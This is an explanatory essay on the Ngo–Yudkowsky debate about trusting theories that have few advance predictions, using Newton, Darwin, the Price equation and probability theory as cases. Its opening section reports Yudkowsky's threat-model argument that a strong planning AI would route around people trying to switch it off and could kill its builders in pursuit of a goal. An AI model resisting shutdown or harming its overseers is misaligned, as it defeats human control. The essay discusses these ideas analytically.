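# Newton, Darwin and probability theory in the Ngo–Yudkowsky debate on when to trust a theory

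## What Ngo asked and how Yudkowsky answered

The Ngo–Yudkowsky debate is a set of written conversations, begun in September 2021, about how hard it will be to make advanced artificial intelligence safe. The two men also argued about how far to trust a theory that fits what is already known but has made few successful predictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, and one of the first people to argue that AI might end humanity. Richard Ngo had been a research engineer at the AI company DeepMind and was working on governance and forecasting at its rival OpenAI when Filan (2022) interviewed him about the debate in *13 - First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. The two wrote to each other on the chat service Discord, with Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares moderating. MIRI published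 the logs nearly unedited, along with conversations among other researchers, as the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, and announced the last of them in its *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022).

### Expected utility and consequentialism

Yudkowsky's forecasts leaned on expected utility theory, a mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. An agent that fits the theory gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, for how much the agent wants it. For every act open to it, the agent also gives each outcome a probability. The expected utility of an act *a* is then a sum over all the outcomes *o*:

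EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *a*, and U(*o*) is its utility. The agent picks the act with the highest sum.

Suppose a courier values arriving early at 10, arriving late at 7 and not arriving at 0. The mountain road has an 80% chance of getting her there early and otherwise leaves her stuck, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The valley road always gets her there late, so its expected utility is 7, and she takes the mountain road. If snow cuts her chance of getting over the mountain to 60%, the mountain road's expected utility falls to 6 and she takes the valley road, though her preferences haven't changed. Expected utility theory covers only how her preferences and expectations combine, not what she should want.

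Yudkowsky uses "consequentialism" to mean a process that, in MIRI's gloss, "searches paths through time and selects high-scoring ones for output", not the ethical doctrine of that name. On 8 September he and Ngo applied the idea to a cat. Yudkowsky counted the whole animal as a "baby consequentialist" simply because its limbs tend to end up where the mouse is, wherever the mouse starts. The cat need not picture a plan, since evolution tuned some of its reflexes and past failures tuned others, all towards catching mice. He also asked people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that has no mind but emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips, even if those outputs kill its builders. He thought the danger came from the strength of the search, regardless of what carried it out.

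Yudkowsky's forecast needed both ideas. He thought humanity would survive only if someone used an AI for a feat, about as hard as designing molecular machines, that would stop everyone else from building a lethal system. A plan for such a feat has to get around obstacles, including people who try to switch the AI off. Soares compared such a plan to a laser beam that must refocus in fog and redirect itself when it meets a mirror to hit a small, distant target. Its operators want it to correct for all fog and mirrors except those they put in its way themselves.

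Expected utility entered as the reason to expect AI of this kind in the first place. A mind that solves enough hard problems has to stop "stepping on" its own feet, in Yudkowsky's phrase, and weighing outcomes by value and likelihood is the form he thought the resulting coherence would take. Since the pattern is simple, he expected it to carry over from the tasks in an AI's training to tasks that nobody trained it on. (He asked readers not to reduce his case to one key idea, and these two are only part of it.)

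Ngo accepted a good deal of this. He told Filan that he and Yudkowsky agreed much more than the transcripts suggest, and that exempting humans from its plans would become increasingly unnatural for an AI with strong planning abilities. But he questioned how tightly the abstraction applied, since what holds for a vastly superhuman mind might not hold for a system somewhat better than people at research. He hoped such intermediate systems could help make their successors safe, so it mattered to him whether the abstraction had ever been right about anything closer to present experience.

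### The session of 14 September

The third session opened with a forecast from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky had focused on the prospect of AI that rewrites and improves itself, but by 2021 AI had become much more capable without doing so, largely through more computing power. Ngo took this as a warning that even powerful abstractions get messy when applied to the real world. Yudkowsky said his argument had been sound about its own subject and that something else had simply happened first. Ngo answered that an argument that relies on an unstated assumption that nothing else will intervene becomes wrong when something does. Yudkowsky wrote "Sure" and added that one learns to state such premises explicitly.

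Ngo then asked what a utility function is defined over, for example in a human. Yudkowsky proposed an exercise instead of giving a definition: take someone whose choices supposedly contradict the theory, and find a series of trades that drains that person's money. In a textbook case, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a little for each swap, and the swaps can be repeated until the money runs out. Yudkowsky thought the concept would become clear after a few dozen of these exercises.

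Ngo asked about an agent whose sense of honour makes it turn money down. Yudkowsky answered that either an observer can see honour as a means of steering towards some destination, or honour is not the kind of thing that selection for other outcomes would have produced. Ngo pointed out that evolution gave people instincts against killing, yet people seldom experience them as a means to anything. Yudkowsky replied that people see their own workings poorly, and that the structure is consequentialist whether or not they notice. Ngo then objected that evolution had shaped this structure for a different environment, so it should carry over only where the new environment closely resembles the old one or where people can reflect on what they are doing. "False," Yudkowsky replied, arguing that the brain is large but the coherence in it is simple, and that a very simple pattern can generalise across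 weak similarities.

Shortly before the break, Yudkowsky complained about the people he usually argued with in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He said they had no experience using a generalisation that reliably extends to new and unobvious cases. When he called something an instance of consequentialism, they took him for the sort of person who blames capitalism for everything wrong with the world.

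Ngo returned to this after the break with what he later said he had intended as a quick clarification. He suggested that predictive power is one sign of real hidden order. He then asked whether Yudkowsky counted the predictive successes of economics as important evidence for expected utility theory, or whether there was something else.

Yudkowsky said the Apollo space programme was "much deeper evidence". He wrote that "protein blobs" trained to run around the savanna also go to the moon. Natural selection never rewarded anyone for building a rocket. He had made the same point about nuclear power six days earlier, when he said that genes selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals also enabled humans to build reactors. He took this to mean that selection had produced a general capacity for reaching outcomes. He added that anyone who linked utility mainly with economics was thinking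 of it far too narrowly.

Ngo, however, wanted successful predictions that somebody had made with the theory, not evidence in general. Yudkowsky conceded that this "doesn't tend to happen a lot", because people had already made shallower predictions that overlapped with the theory's deep ones, and he gave a parallel from evolutionary psychology. Ngo granted that most of a theory's predictions will already be known. But he argued that biologists had drawn novel predictions from the theory of evolution, and that expected utility should have yielded some too if it was as powerful as Yudkowsky believed. Yudkowsky then offered a prediction about how a heavily trained AI would come to weigh its plans, but nobody could check it yet, and Ngo repeated that he was asking about successes.

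Yudkowsky predicted, with some sarcasm, that people would want some things more than others, think some possibilities likelier than others, and do what they expected to get them the things they wanted most. Ngo said it would be very strange for a theory that "makes such strong claims about things we can't yet verify" to shed no light on anything we can check. Yudkowsky answered that the theory makes the same kind of claim about both. If a regulation stops someone from making money, for example, the theory predicts that they will look for a way around it, and he said his fears about AI came from nothing more exotic than that. When Ngo objected that any theory can be made to fit what has already happened, Yudkowsky said this was true only of people who derive their predictions badly. Ngo agreed, and said the question was whether Yudkowsky was deriving his correctly.

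Ngo worried that people who find a theory that fits the existing data beautifully tend to overestimate, sometimes wildly, how much the data favour it. Science's remedy is to make predictions that could turn out false, and Ngo thought this was close to the only reliable one. Yet Yudkowsky seemed unconcerned that nobody had applied it to expected utility. Yudkowsky had written about this at length in the Sequences, his earlier essays on reasoning, and he regarded the demand for a good enough advance prediction (one stated before anyone knows the answer) as an excuse people use to dismiss sound ideas. He asked Ngo what he would accept as proof of the theory if it were true.

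Ngo answered in general terms that he expected deeper theories to make more and stronger predictions and to "shed light in all sorts of unexpected places", and he was unsure whether expected utility theory was deep or shallow. Yudkowsky replied that there are only two major data points for general problem-solvers, natural selection and human beings, and that anyone who declines to reason from them will end up relying on some other theory without admitting it. Ngo thought the shortage of data made things worse, since nobody had used expected utility theory to predict anything about even those two. Yudkowsky said he would love to have detailed predictions that experiments had confirmed and no other theory had made, but he compared this to wanting ten billion dollars.

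Yudkowsky told Ngo to "just look at the water". The phrase comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, who met students in Brazil who had learned that light reflected from "a medium with an index" is polarised. They had not realised that this applied to sunlight reflected off water. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was making the same mistake by looking for something more special than the ordinary fact that people want things and act on what they expect.

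Ngo tried to find common ground by asking whether Yudkowsky at least agreed that deep, fundamental theories tend to have a wide range of applications, including some that nobody had thought of. Yudkowsky said he did not know what Ngo meant by the term, and asked whether it covered numbers, addition, probability, or the logical notion of a valid step in reasoning. Ngo said it covered the first three, and that all of them had led to very successful novel predictions. Yudkowsky asked for an example from probability.

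Ngo referred to "most applications of the central limit theorem." The theorem is that, under quite general conditions, the sum of many independent random quantities roughly follows a bell curve, even when the individual quantities are distributed very differently. A pollster can use it to work out, before asking anyone a question, how far a sample's result is likely to be from the true figure.

Yudkowsky answered that, in that case, he should get to claim every optimisation algorithm that uses expected utility, "optimal stopping and all the rest". Optimal stopping is the mathematics of when to stop searching and accept an offer, as when a house seller compares the current bid with the expected value of waiting for a better one. But Yudkowsky himself called this move "cheap and indeed invalid" and thought it had little bearing on what happens inside an advanced AI. Ngo found such examples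 better than nothing but still unsatisfying, because they seemed to him to draw on the theory's shallower properties.

When the argument turned to confidence, Yudkowsky said that he did allow for the risk of fooling himself, and then went on. Had the subject been thermodynamics, he would simply have said that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, and there would have been no debate. Without a formal theory that had made detailed and correct advance predictions, he made a weaker claim, "it sure looks like X", and watched for a miracle, his word for a surprise that would break his model in humanity's favour. He was still pessimistic. Earlier that day he had put the chance of rescue by such a surprise below 10 per cent, largely because he thought people were unprepared to take advantage of one. He also mentioned superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting political events,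 who often do well in murkier matters without an explicit theory.

Ngo said he had never recommended helplessness. He said he had pointed to a warning sign that had often proved valuable in the past, and that Yudkowsky was ignoring it and denying that such signs existed. Yudkowsky replied that a man lost in a forest tries to work out which way is north, trusting his guess less than he would trust a map, rather than lamenting his lack of an experimentally tested forest theory. Ngo answered that he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky did, so the weaknesses of the theory implying they were lost were relevant.

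Soares said Ngo and Yudkowsky were going in a circle and suggested that each paraphrase the other. Yudkowsky said he would have trouble with that, because he found "epistemic helplessness" painful to type out. Soares suspected an underlying disagreement about how much one can conclude from a given observation, which might explain why the same facts led Yudkowsky to concentrate his probabilities while Ngo's stayed spread out. They didn't pursue this, and after a five-minute break they talked about governments.

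### The countercharge

About an hour later, Yudkowsky returned to the subject after Ngo asked for his biggest disagreement with "Takeoff Speeds", a 2018 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy gradually, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Human evolution is a difficult case for this view because a modest change from the brain of a chimpanzee-like ancestor brought an enormous jump in what the species could do. Christiano argued that evolution had not been selecting for general usefulness, whereas engineers will select for it.

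Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had thought to demand detailed predictions from the theories in that essay. He said much of it explained why they shouldn't be expected to account even for the known record of human evolution, and added sarcastically that an evenhanded judge must have thought it even worse than a theory that merely explains a few old facts. He wrote that some criticisms left a bad taste in his mouth because people voice them on "incredibly selective occasions". Ngo did not reply to the charge in the log. He wrote next that he now had a reasonable outline of Yudkowsky's views, had not changed his mind much so far, and thought the dispute had come to depend to a surprising extent on how fast AI would take off. Within two hours Yudkowsky was going through the essay passage by passage, in the log where he and Christiano went on to debate it directly. He granted that evolution and engineering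 differ, but called inferring a smooth path from that difference an "argument from ignorance".

Ngo had still not named an observation that expected utility theory should have predicted by now if it were as deep as Yudkowsky thought, and Yudkowsky had not explained how someone without his years of practice could tell a correct derivation from one that merely sounded right. They had not agreed on whether a theorem's usefulness counts as a successful prediction, or on whether any predictions justified the trust they both placed in probability theory. Yudkowsky later addressed the last point in a comment on the published log, suggesting that Ngo's mistake was to treat probability theory as the same kind of theory as Newton's law of gravity.

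## Physical laws, natural selection and mathematics: what could show each to be wrong

Yudkowsky wrote a comment criticizing Ngo's appeal to the central limit theorem in November 2021, when MIRI published the log of the September session. He suggested that Ngo had grown up believing that powerful theories make bold advance predictions, as Newtonian gravity did with the planet Neptune. On this account, Ngo felt he should be able to name a similar prediction for probability theory, because it also sounds powerful and the people around him trust it, and he cited a famous theorem when he couldn't think of one.

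MIRI's Rob Bensinger later quoted the comment and Ngo's reply in another log in the series, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. The comment's main premise is that gravity and probability theory are "very different kinds of ideas, ontologically speaking". Newton's law is empirical, so the planets could turn out not to follow it. The theorems of probability are what Yudkowsky called validities, truths that follow from definitions and axioms. He had held this view for years. In his earlier essay *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, he credits the physicist E. T. Jaynes with stressing that the theorems follow inevitably, as any theorem does.

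Yudkowsky inferred that the two kinds of idea have to meet different standards. Someone with a new theory of gravity has to show that nature obeys it. Someone who thinks arithmetic is a good tool for organising what little we know about a rarely observed phenomenon has to show that arithmetic fits the phenomenon. Ngo should therefore ask how anyone knows that a real thing comes close to the abstraction, and stop asking for proof that the abstraction is powerful. (Yudkowsky said that explaining the second standard properly would take a series of essays he had no time to write, so this is the least developed part of his argument.)

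He illustrated the mistake with a confused visitor to Newton. The visitor demands proof that calculus is impressive enough to describe the planets, and hopes to see a valuable object it has produced, like the prized achievements of alchemy. A sensible question would be how Newton knows that these particular parts of calculus are true of the planets.

The visitor is clearly confused, but Newton would still have to answer the sensible question. So if Yudkowsky is right, we should ask for evidence that some real thing satisfies the mathematics' assumptions, rather than evidence for the mathematics itself. Successful predictions may be part of that evidence, as they were for Newton.

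### Neptune and Vulcan

Newton's law of gravity gives the force between two bodies of masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r*:

F = G *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

An astronomer cannot work out where Uranus will be on a given date from Newton's theory alone. The astronomer also needs the masses and positions of the other bodies in the solar system, and has to assume that nothing else is pulling on Uranus hard enough to matter. These extra premises are called auxiliary assumptions. By the 1840s astronomers could see that Uranus was off the path they had calculated for it, so either the theory or at least one auxiliary assumption was false, but they could not tell which by logic alone.

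Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England both kept Newton's law and gave up the assumption that astronomers already knew of every large planet. Each used the errors in Uranus's predicted position to calculate where an unseen planet would have to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle pointed the Berlin Observatory's telescope where Le Verrier told him to and found Neptune on the first night, within a degree of that spot. Le Verrier and Adams had got the planet's distance wrong, because they guessed it with the help of a rule of thumb about the spacing of planets that Neptune does not follow. The error had little effect on the direction they calculated for those years.

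Le Verrier tried the same thing with Mercury. The point where Mercury passes closest to the sun moves slowly around the sun, and in 1859 he reported that it was moving faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. The excess is about 43 arcseconds a century, or an eightieth of a degree. He proposed that one or more bodies were circling inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor said he had seen one crossing the sun, and astronomers named it Vulcan. Observers looked for it during eclipses for decades without finding it.

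This time the law was wrong. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall noted that the excess would disappear if gravity fell off with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. His proposal failed for other reasons, but it shows that the exponent in an empirical law could have been slightly different, and that only observation could settle it. In November 1915 Einstein calculated the missing 43 arcseconds from general relativity, his new theory of gravity, without adding a planet or adjusting a number to fit.

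In 1859 Le Verrier had good reason to propose an unseen planet, since doing so had worked in 1846. Rescuing a law with a new auxiliary assumption is respectable if people can check the assumption separately, and astronomers could look for both planets with telescopes. But checking took a long time to settle anything. Newton's law was 159 years old when astronomers used it to find Neptune, and they kept using it for more than half a century after Le Verrier announced the problem with Mercury.

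### A hundred coin tosses

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 100 times and the tosses are independent, so that knowing how some of them landed is no help in guessing the rest. There are 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely sequences of heads and tails. If C(100, *k*) is the number of them that contain exactly *k* heads, then

P(*k* heads) = C(100, *k*) / 2¹⁰⁰

Adding this up for every *k* from 40 to 60 gives about 0.96, so between 40 and 60 heads will come up about 96% of the time.

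Now suppose the tosses come in pairs, and the second toss of each pair always lands the same way as the first. Each toss still has an even chance of heads, so the average is still 50. But there are only 50 independent events, each adding two heads or none, so the totals spread out more. Their standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, rises from 5 to about 7.1. The chance of getting between 40 and 60 heads, which requires between 20 and 30 pairs to land heads, is about 88%.

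An experimenter who tosses the coin in 200 batches of 100 should find about 193 batches within the range if the tosses are independent, and about 176 if they are paired. If she gets 176, she will look for whatever is linking the tosses rather than announce that she has refuted the formula, and she will use the same mathematics to work out that pairing would explain her result. But she can't tell from this count alone which assumption has failed. Independent tosses of a coin that lands heads a little under 55% of the time would also put about 176 batches within the range. She could test for that bias by checking whether the batches average 50 heads or nearly 55.

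Like the astronomers, she has several premises she could give up. But the astronomers eventually had to give up the law, while no run of tosses could make her give up the theorem. If its proof contained a mistake, someone would find it by checking the proof.

In the September argument about the central limit theorem, Ngo correctly said that a pollster who uses the theorem can make a novel and successful prediction. Her success is evidence that her respondents behaved enough like independent draws from the population, but it is not evidence for the theorem, which needed none. To that extent, Yudkowsky was right that Ngo had grouped two different things together.

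Einstein said in "Geometry and Experience", a lecture he gave in Berlin in January 1921, that mathematical statements are certain only as far as they do not refer to reality. Euclid's theorems follow from his axioms whatever the world is like. To learn anything about real objects from them, a physicist must also assume that solid bodies can be arranged in the ways Euclid's figures can. Einstein called the combination "practical geometry" and treated it as a branch of physics. General relativity implies that the assumption about solid bodies is slightly false near a heavy body such as the sun, but Euclid's theorems still follow from his axioms.

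The French mathematician Henri Poincaré had pointed out that observation tests only geometry and physics together, so a physicist could keep Euclidean geometry by complicating the laws about how rulers behave. Einstein thought Poincaré was right in principle, but did not think physics was yet in a position to work that way. So even when theorems are clearly separated from facts, people have some choice about which part of a working theory to revise.

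### Natural selection as a middle case

Ngo agreed that nobody should question the use of calculus in mechanics, because its application there is so clearly defined, but he first wanted to know whether Yudkowsky's abstraction was as well defined. He brought in evolutionary theory as a halfway case, partly a new abstraction and partly a new empirical truth, and warned that it is easy to apply its abstraction in a confused way to things like cultural evolution.

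Another commenter on the Ngo–Yudkowsky log replied that evolution by natural selection is a "Platonic inevitability", just as probability theory and Newtonian mechanics are, and recommended the philosopher Daniel Dennett's book *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* for the intuition. Newtonian mechanics can't belong on that list, because it gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong. The commenter also suggested, more usefully, that someone who has matched the theory to a few real systems hardly needs to repeat the work for each new one. The paired tosses are a reason for caution, because someone who had tested a thousand ordinary coins would have no reason to expect them.

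Someone else in the thread wondered whether Ngo had meant the claim that all life on Earth descends from a common pool of ancestors. Darwin argued both for this and for natural selection, but the two claims need different evidence.

Suppose half the cells in a colony of bacteria resist an antibiotic, and resistant cells leave 11 descendants for every 10 that the others leave. If every descendant takes after its parent, 55 cells in every 105, or 52.4%, will be resistant in the next generation. This follows from arithmetic, without growing any bacteria. If resistance isn't heritable, and half of all descendants have it regardless of their parent, the share stays at 50% however many more descendants the resistant cells leave.

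Biologists have a general formula for such cases, the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*) / w̄

Here *z* is the trait (1 for a resistant cell and 0 otherwise), *w* is a cell's number of descendants, w̄ is the average of *w*, and Δ*z* is the difference between a parent's trait and the average among its offspring. The first term measures how strongly the trait is associated with leaving more descendants, and the second measures how much offspring differ from their parents. In the colony, the first term is +2.4 percentage points. The second is zero if offspring have the same trait as their parents, but if resistance isn't heritable, the second is −2.4 points and cancels the first.

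The Price equation holds for any population because it is a statistical identity. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* argues that its terms describe causes only if biologists add assumptions about what causes what. One such assumption is that the resistant cells left more descendants because they were resistant, and not because they happened to live in the warmer half of the dish.

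None of this implies common descent. Life could have begun several times, with selection acting on each line, or a single family tree could have branched through chance changes alone. Biologists infer shared ancestry from evidence such as the genetic code that almost all organisms share. A commenter called Vaniver made a similar distinction, saying they could imagine a universe in which species did not arise by evolution, but not one in which all the elements of evolution were present and evolution failed to happen.

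Even that is a little too strong for a finite population, because a helpful mutation can be lost by chance. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a new mutation with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of establishing itself. Usually the few individuals that first carry it fail to pass it on.

Darwin made his best-known advance prediction by applying the theory to a particular flower. In his 1862 book on orchids, he described a species from Madagascar that keeps its nectar at the bottom of a tube nearly a foot long. He predicted that the island had a moth whose tongue could reach it. In 1867 Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at natural selection independently, told naturalists to look for the moth as confidently as astronomers had looked for Neptune. Two entomologists described a suitable hawkmoth in 1903.

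The prediction could have failed, so it was a real test, but it did not depend on natural selection. Darwin needed to assume that the tube had a function, that an insect pollinated the orchid and that the insect was not extinct. Someone who thought God had designed the orchid could have assumed all of this and made the same prediction. If naturalists had established that there was no such moth, they would have refuted Darwin's account of this orchid but not the arithmetic of selection.

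The philosopher Karl Popper thought this sort of immunity was a defect. According to Brush's *Popper and Evolution*, he held that a scientific theory must make testable predictions of things nobody has yet observed, which is close to what Ngo asked of expected utility theory. In 1974 Popper concluded that evolutionary theory contains no testable laws and is therefore a "metaphysical research programme". Dolbeault (2024), in *Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program?*, says that by Darwinism Popper meant the explanation of evolution by natural selection, so his complaint was not about common descent. Opponents of evolution used Popper's philosophy in the American disputes of the early 1980s, and Brush found that they were still using it a decade later.

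By then Popper had publicly taken the charge back in the first Darwin Lecture, which he gave in 1977, as O'Hear (2010) notes in *Popper and Darwinism*, and published the following year. He now said that the theory of natural selection can be stated in a testable form, and that in this form it has exceptions. But Elgin and Sober (2017) argue in *Popper's Shifting Appraisal of Evolutionary Theory* that he had not changed his mind about the substance of his original claim. The two positions are compatible, because biologists can test whether selection produced a given organ, and sometimes find that it didn't, without having a general law of selection that an observation could refute.

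Elliott Sober doesn't think the lack of such a law is embarrassing. Sober (1997) argued that evolution follows models that people can know to be true a priori, that is, without observation. Philosophers have usually required laws of nature to be empirical, but he left open whether they must be. He developed the idea in "A Priori Causal Models of Natural Selection" (2011). One example is the principle that if one heritable trait is fitter than another, the difference would promote the spread of the fitter trait. He regarded this principle as both a priori and causal, and he thought statements like it were central to explanations in biology.

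Marc Lange and Alexander Rosenberg replied in the same year. They accepted that some causal statements are a priori but called them only "minimally causal". Saying that opium sends people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power leaves out the chemistry that causes the sleep, and they thought "fitter" was uninformative in the same way. They also described a mother who tries to share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 isn't divisible by three, but in their view this isn't a causal explanation, because no arrangement of causes could have let her succeed.

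Elgin and Sober replied in *Causal, A Priori True, and Explanatory* (2015) that every causal statement leaves out something important. They added that, unlike the strawberry case, a statement about what promotes an outcome doesn't make the outcome inevitable. They also complained that Lange and Rosenberg had ignored Sober's less trivial examples, including R. A. Fisher's model of the sex ratio. If a population has more daughters than sons, the average son will have more children than the average daughter, since every child has one father and one mother. Parents who produce extra sons therefore get more grandchildren, and any heritable tendency to produce sons spreads until the surplus of daughters is gone.

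Fisher's model assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population. That assumption can fail, just as independence can fail for the coin. In some tiny wasps, brothers compete mainly with one another to mate with their own sisters, so extra sons are mostly wasted. In 1967 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed why mothers in such species should produce far more daughters than sons, as they do.

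Both sides of the philosophical dispute agree that some statements of this kind are a priori and explanatory, but disagree about whether the explanations count as causal. Their agreement helps Yudkowsky's case. If Sober is right about selection, a truth that no experiment could overturn can still be important in explaining the world, but only where its conditions hold.

### Momentum, fitness and theories nobody can imagine false

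Ngo had already drawn this comparison in 2018, when he asked whether rationality is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with a precise equation and prove things about it, but biologists cannot write a simple equation for an organism's fitness, because fitness depends on practically everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo was sceptical of the view that rationality is like momentum, which he called "realism about rationality". He admitted that people's ability to cope with situations they never evolved for counts in favour of realism, but he pointed out that an animal can also be fit in a new environment without fitness becoming any easier to formalise.

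MIRI's Abram Demski replied that he also thought rationality was closer to fitness, but that this was no reason to give up on a theory. Biologists can't write down an organism's fitness function, but they would be much worse off without the theory of evolution. The bacteria example partly supports him, because the calculation took the numbers of descendants as given and was exact even though no formula could have produced those numbers from the cells' chemistry.

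Ngo later restated his doubt by comparing rationality to fitness. He could make sense of one animal being fitter than another but not of a "perfectly fit" animal, and he suspected that perfect rationality might be equally meaningless. If so, a theory of ideal agents could be mathematically sound but still a poor guide to the AI systems people build.

In the 2021 thread, Vaniver defended Yudkowsky's attitude with an example from thermodynamics. A heat engine that takes in heat at temperature *T*ₕ and gives off waste heat at *T*꜀ can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*꜀/*T*ₕ of the heat it takes in into work, with both temperatures in kelvin. If *T*ₕ is 500 and *T*꜀ is 300, the limit is 40%. Vaniver would assume that an engine that seemed to exceed the limit had a hidden source of energy, and would doubt thermodynamics only after seeing enough such engines, or a rival theory that explained the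 old observations as well as the new ones.

Le Verrier reasoned in the same way about both Uranus and Mercury, so the habit is sound but can mislead. Another commenter, johnswentworth, described a check on it. When a prediction fails, the theory's defender expects to find that some minor modelling assumption was false, and looks for the error. If the defender finds no such error, that should count heavily against the theory.

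The commenter dxu went further than Vaniver, arguing that people who understand certain theories well enough can no longer imagine a coherent world in which those theories are false. Emmy Noether's theorem, which links conserved quantities to symmetries in the laws of physics, implies that energy is conserved if those laws are the same at all times. Anyone who understands this, dxu argued, can't picture a universe just like ours except that energy isn't conserved. dxu also derived the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder tends to grow, from the universe having begun in a highly ordered state with no matching constraint on how it ends. To shake dxu's confidence, a critic would have to find a flaw in these derivations or show that physics lacks the features they start from. General worries about bias or a lack of advance predictions would do little to change dxu's mind.

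The derivations are conditional, however, and physicists learned by studying the world that the conditions hold in some circumstances but not others. Light from distant galaxies loses energy as the universe expands, and general relativity provides no conserved total that would make up for the loss. This is consistent with Noether's theorem, which doesn't imply that energy is conserved in an expanding universe, because such a universe is not the same at all times. Cosmologists likewise inferred the orderly beginning of the universe from evidence. dxu cannot imagine the premises being true and the conclusion false, but that certainty about the inference doesn't extend to the premises themselves.

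The commenter adamShimi had already made a related point to Vaniver, that one need only imagine a problem addition doesn't suit, such as one where the order of operations matters, rather than a world where addition is wrong. For example, a book given a quarter-turn forwards and then a quarter-turn to the left ends up facing a different way than if the turns come in the opposite order, so adding up the turns doesn't give its final orientation. The commenter suggested that evolution might likewise be the wrong theory for AI, given how engineers build it.

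dxu answered that this was possible but that adamShimi would have to do the work of showing it, by picking out a feature of evolution, explaining how AI differs and proving that the difference undermines the conclusion. adamShimi tentatively agreed. Ngo thought dxu had put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Anyone who accepts a grand analogy until somebody refutes it, he said, will also end up believing in deep theories that link advanced AI to capitalism, to symbolic logic and to much else. Ngo was right about this. Physicists have tested energy conservation in countless experiments, so a sceptic about thermodynamics does have a lot of explaining to do. Nobody in the thread had a comparable body of tests for the claim that advanced AI will fit expected utility theory.

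## Whether a prediction made in advance counts for more than a fact explained afterwards

Ngo may have been wrong to look for a prediction from probability theory like Newtonian gravity's prediction of Neptune, but he could still be right to want predictions from Yudkowsky. He gave two reasons for wanting them, at different times.

In his September debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo argued that people easily overrate how well an elegant theory fits the facts they already have. He said that smarter people than either of them had been dramatically mistaken in this way. He and Yudkowsky knew more about cognitive biases than those people had, but he thought this advantage largely disappeared if Yudkowsky ignored the possibility that the two of them were biased too.

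Ngo didn't give an example, but Johannes Kepler's first major book, published in 1596, is a good one. Astronomers then knew of six planets, and geometry allows exactly five regular solids, such as the cube, whose faces are all identical. Kepler nested the five solids in the five gaps between the planets' spheres and found that the spacing roughly matched the planets' distances from the sun. He thought he had discovered God's plan for the solar system, but there are more than six planets, and the solids have nothing to do with their distances.

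An advance prediction protects against this because nobody can adjust a theory to fit a fact that nobody knows yet. The protection isn't complete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), some philosophers think key claims in the same book by Kepler were false but still yielded impressive new predictions.

Ngo gave his other reason in the comments on the published log. Most theories that try to unify many different fields, he said, never get as far as being wrong, because they are too vague or ambiguous. He accepted that expected utility theory is well defined in very limited artificial problems. He wanted to know whether it was still a theory when Yudkowsky applied it to the rest of the world, or just a set of intuitions about how the mathematics might carry over. If someone asked him how expected utility theory was wrong about AI,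 he would feel much as if they had asked how fluid dynamics was wrong about the economy. Money flows, after all, and an economy can be more or less turbulent. (He called this comparison exaggerated, since he thought there was something very important in Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism.)

Ngo also compared Yudkowsky to the financier George Soros, whose theory of reflexivity is that investors' beliefs about a market change the market itself. If Soros told Ngo that the theory predicted something, Ngo would have no way to check whether it did, and he felt much the same when Yudkowsky told him what consequentialism predicted. Ngo would ideally have had Yudkowsky explain the whole idea, but that was proving so difficult that his "backup plan" was to ask for impressive advance predictions, which he didn't think Soros could provide. He likened this to asking people to bet on their beliefs. He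 also welcomed an untested prediction about bacteria that johnswentworth offered in the same thread.

Kepler's scheme was well defined, so it would have passed Ngo's second test while failing his first. Soros is a more awkward case than Ngo allowed. In the 1980s he kept a diary of his forecasts and trades as an experiment in applying reflexivity, and his fund made a great deal of money during the experiment. But a talented investor might do well with a vague theory, so successful predictions can be evidence of a person's judgement without showing that anyone else could use the theory.

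### What everyone already knew about sex

Yudkowsky answered the demand for advance predictions with a short dialogue. In it, an evolutionary psychologist predicts that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. A character called Simplicio objects that he doesn't enjoy dressing up for dates. The psychologist explains that she meant orgasms, and Simplicio replies that this is common sense and so not an advance prediction.

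Yudkowsky thought Simplicio was ignoring blatant evidence because it was so familiar, and had no sense of how different things could have been. If evolution hadn't shaped minds, Yudkowsky asked, why shouldn't there be organisms that want to roll down hills instead? More generally, he thought some theories account for the past better than others, provided that people correctly derive what each one implies.

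Ngo agreed that evolutionary psychology explains some obvious facts. But he said that many people had misapplied it or stretched it too far, and that it was very hard to tell who had done so without asking them for advance predictions.

The fact that people enjoy sex supports evolutionary psychology over some rival theories but not others. It is strong evidence against the idea that organisms could have ended up wanting anything, but no evidence against a God who wanted people to multiply, since such a God would also have made sex enjoyable. So Yudkowsky's psychologist goes too far when she says no other theory of human minds makes this prediction.

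### How much a doubtful derivation is worth

Take a theory *T* that an observer thinks has a 25% chance of being true, and a fact *F* that has a probability of 0.9 if *T* is true and 0.3 if one of its rivals is. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of *T* in the light of *F*:

P(*T* | *F*) = P(*F* | *T*) P(*T*) / [P(*F* | *T*) P(*T*) + P(*F* | not *T*) P(not *T*)]

This comes to 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.225), or 50%. The formula doesn't include the date when anyone learned *F*, so a fact everyone has always known can double the theory's probability.

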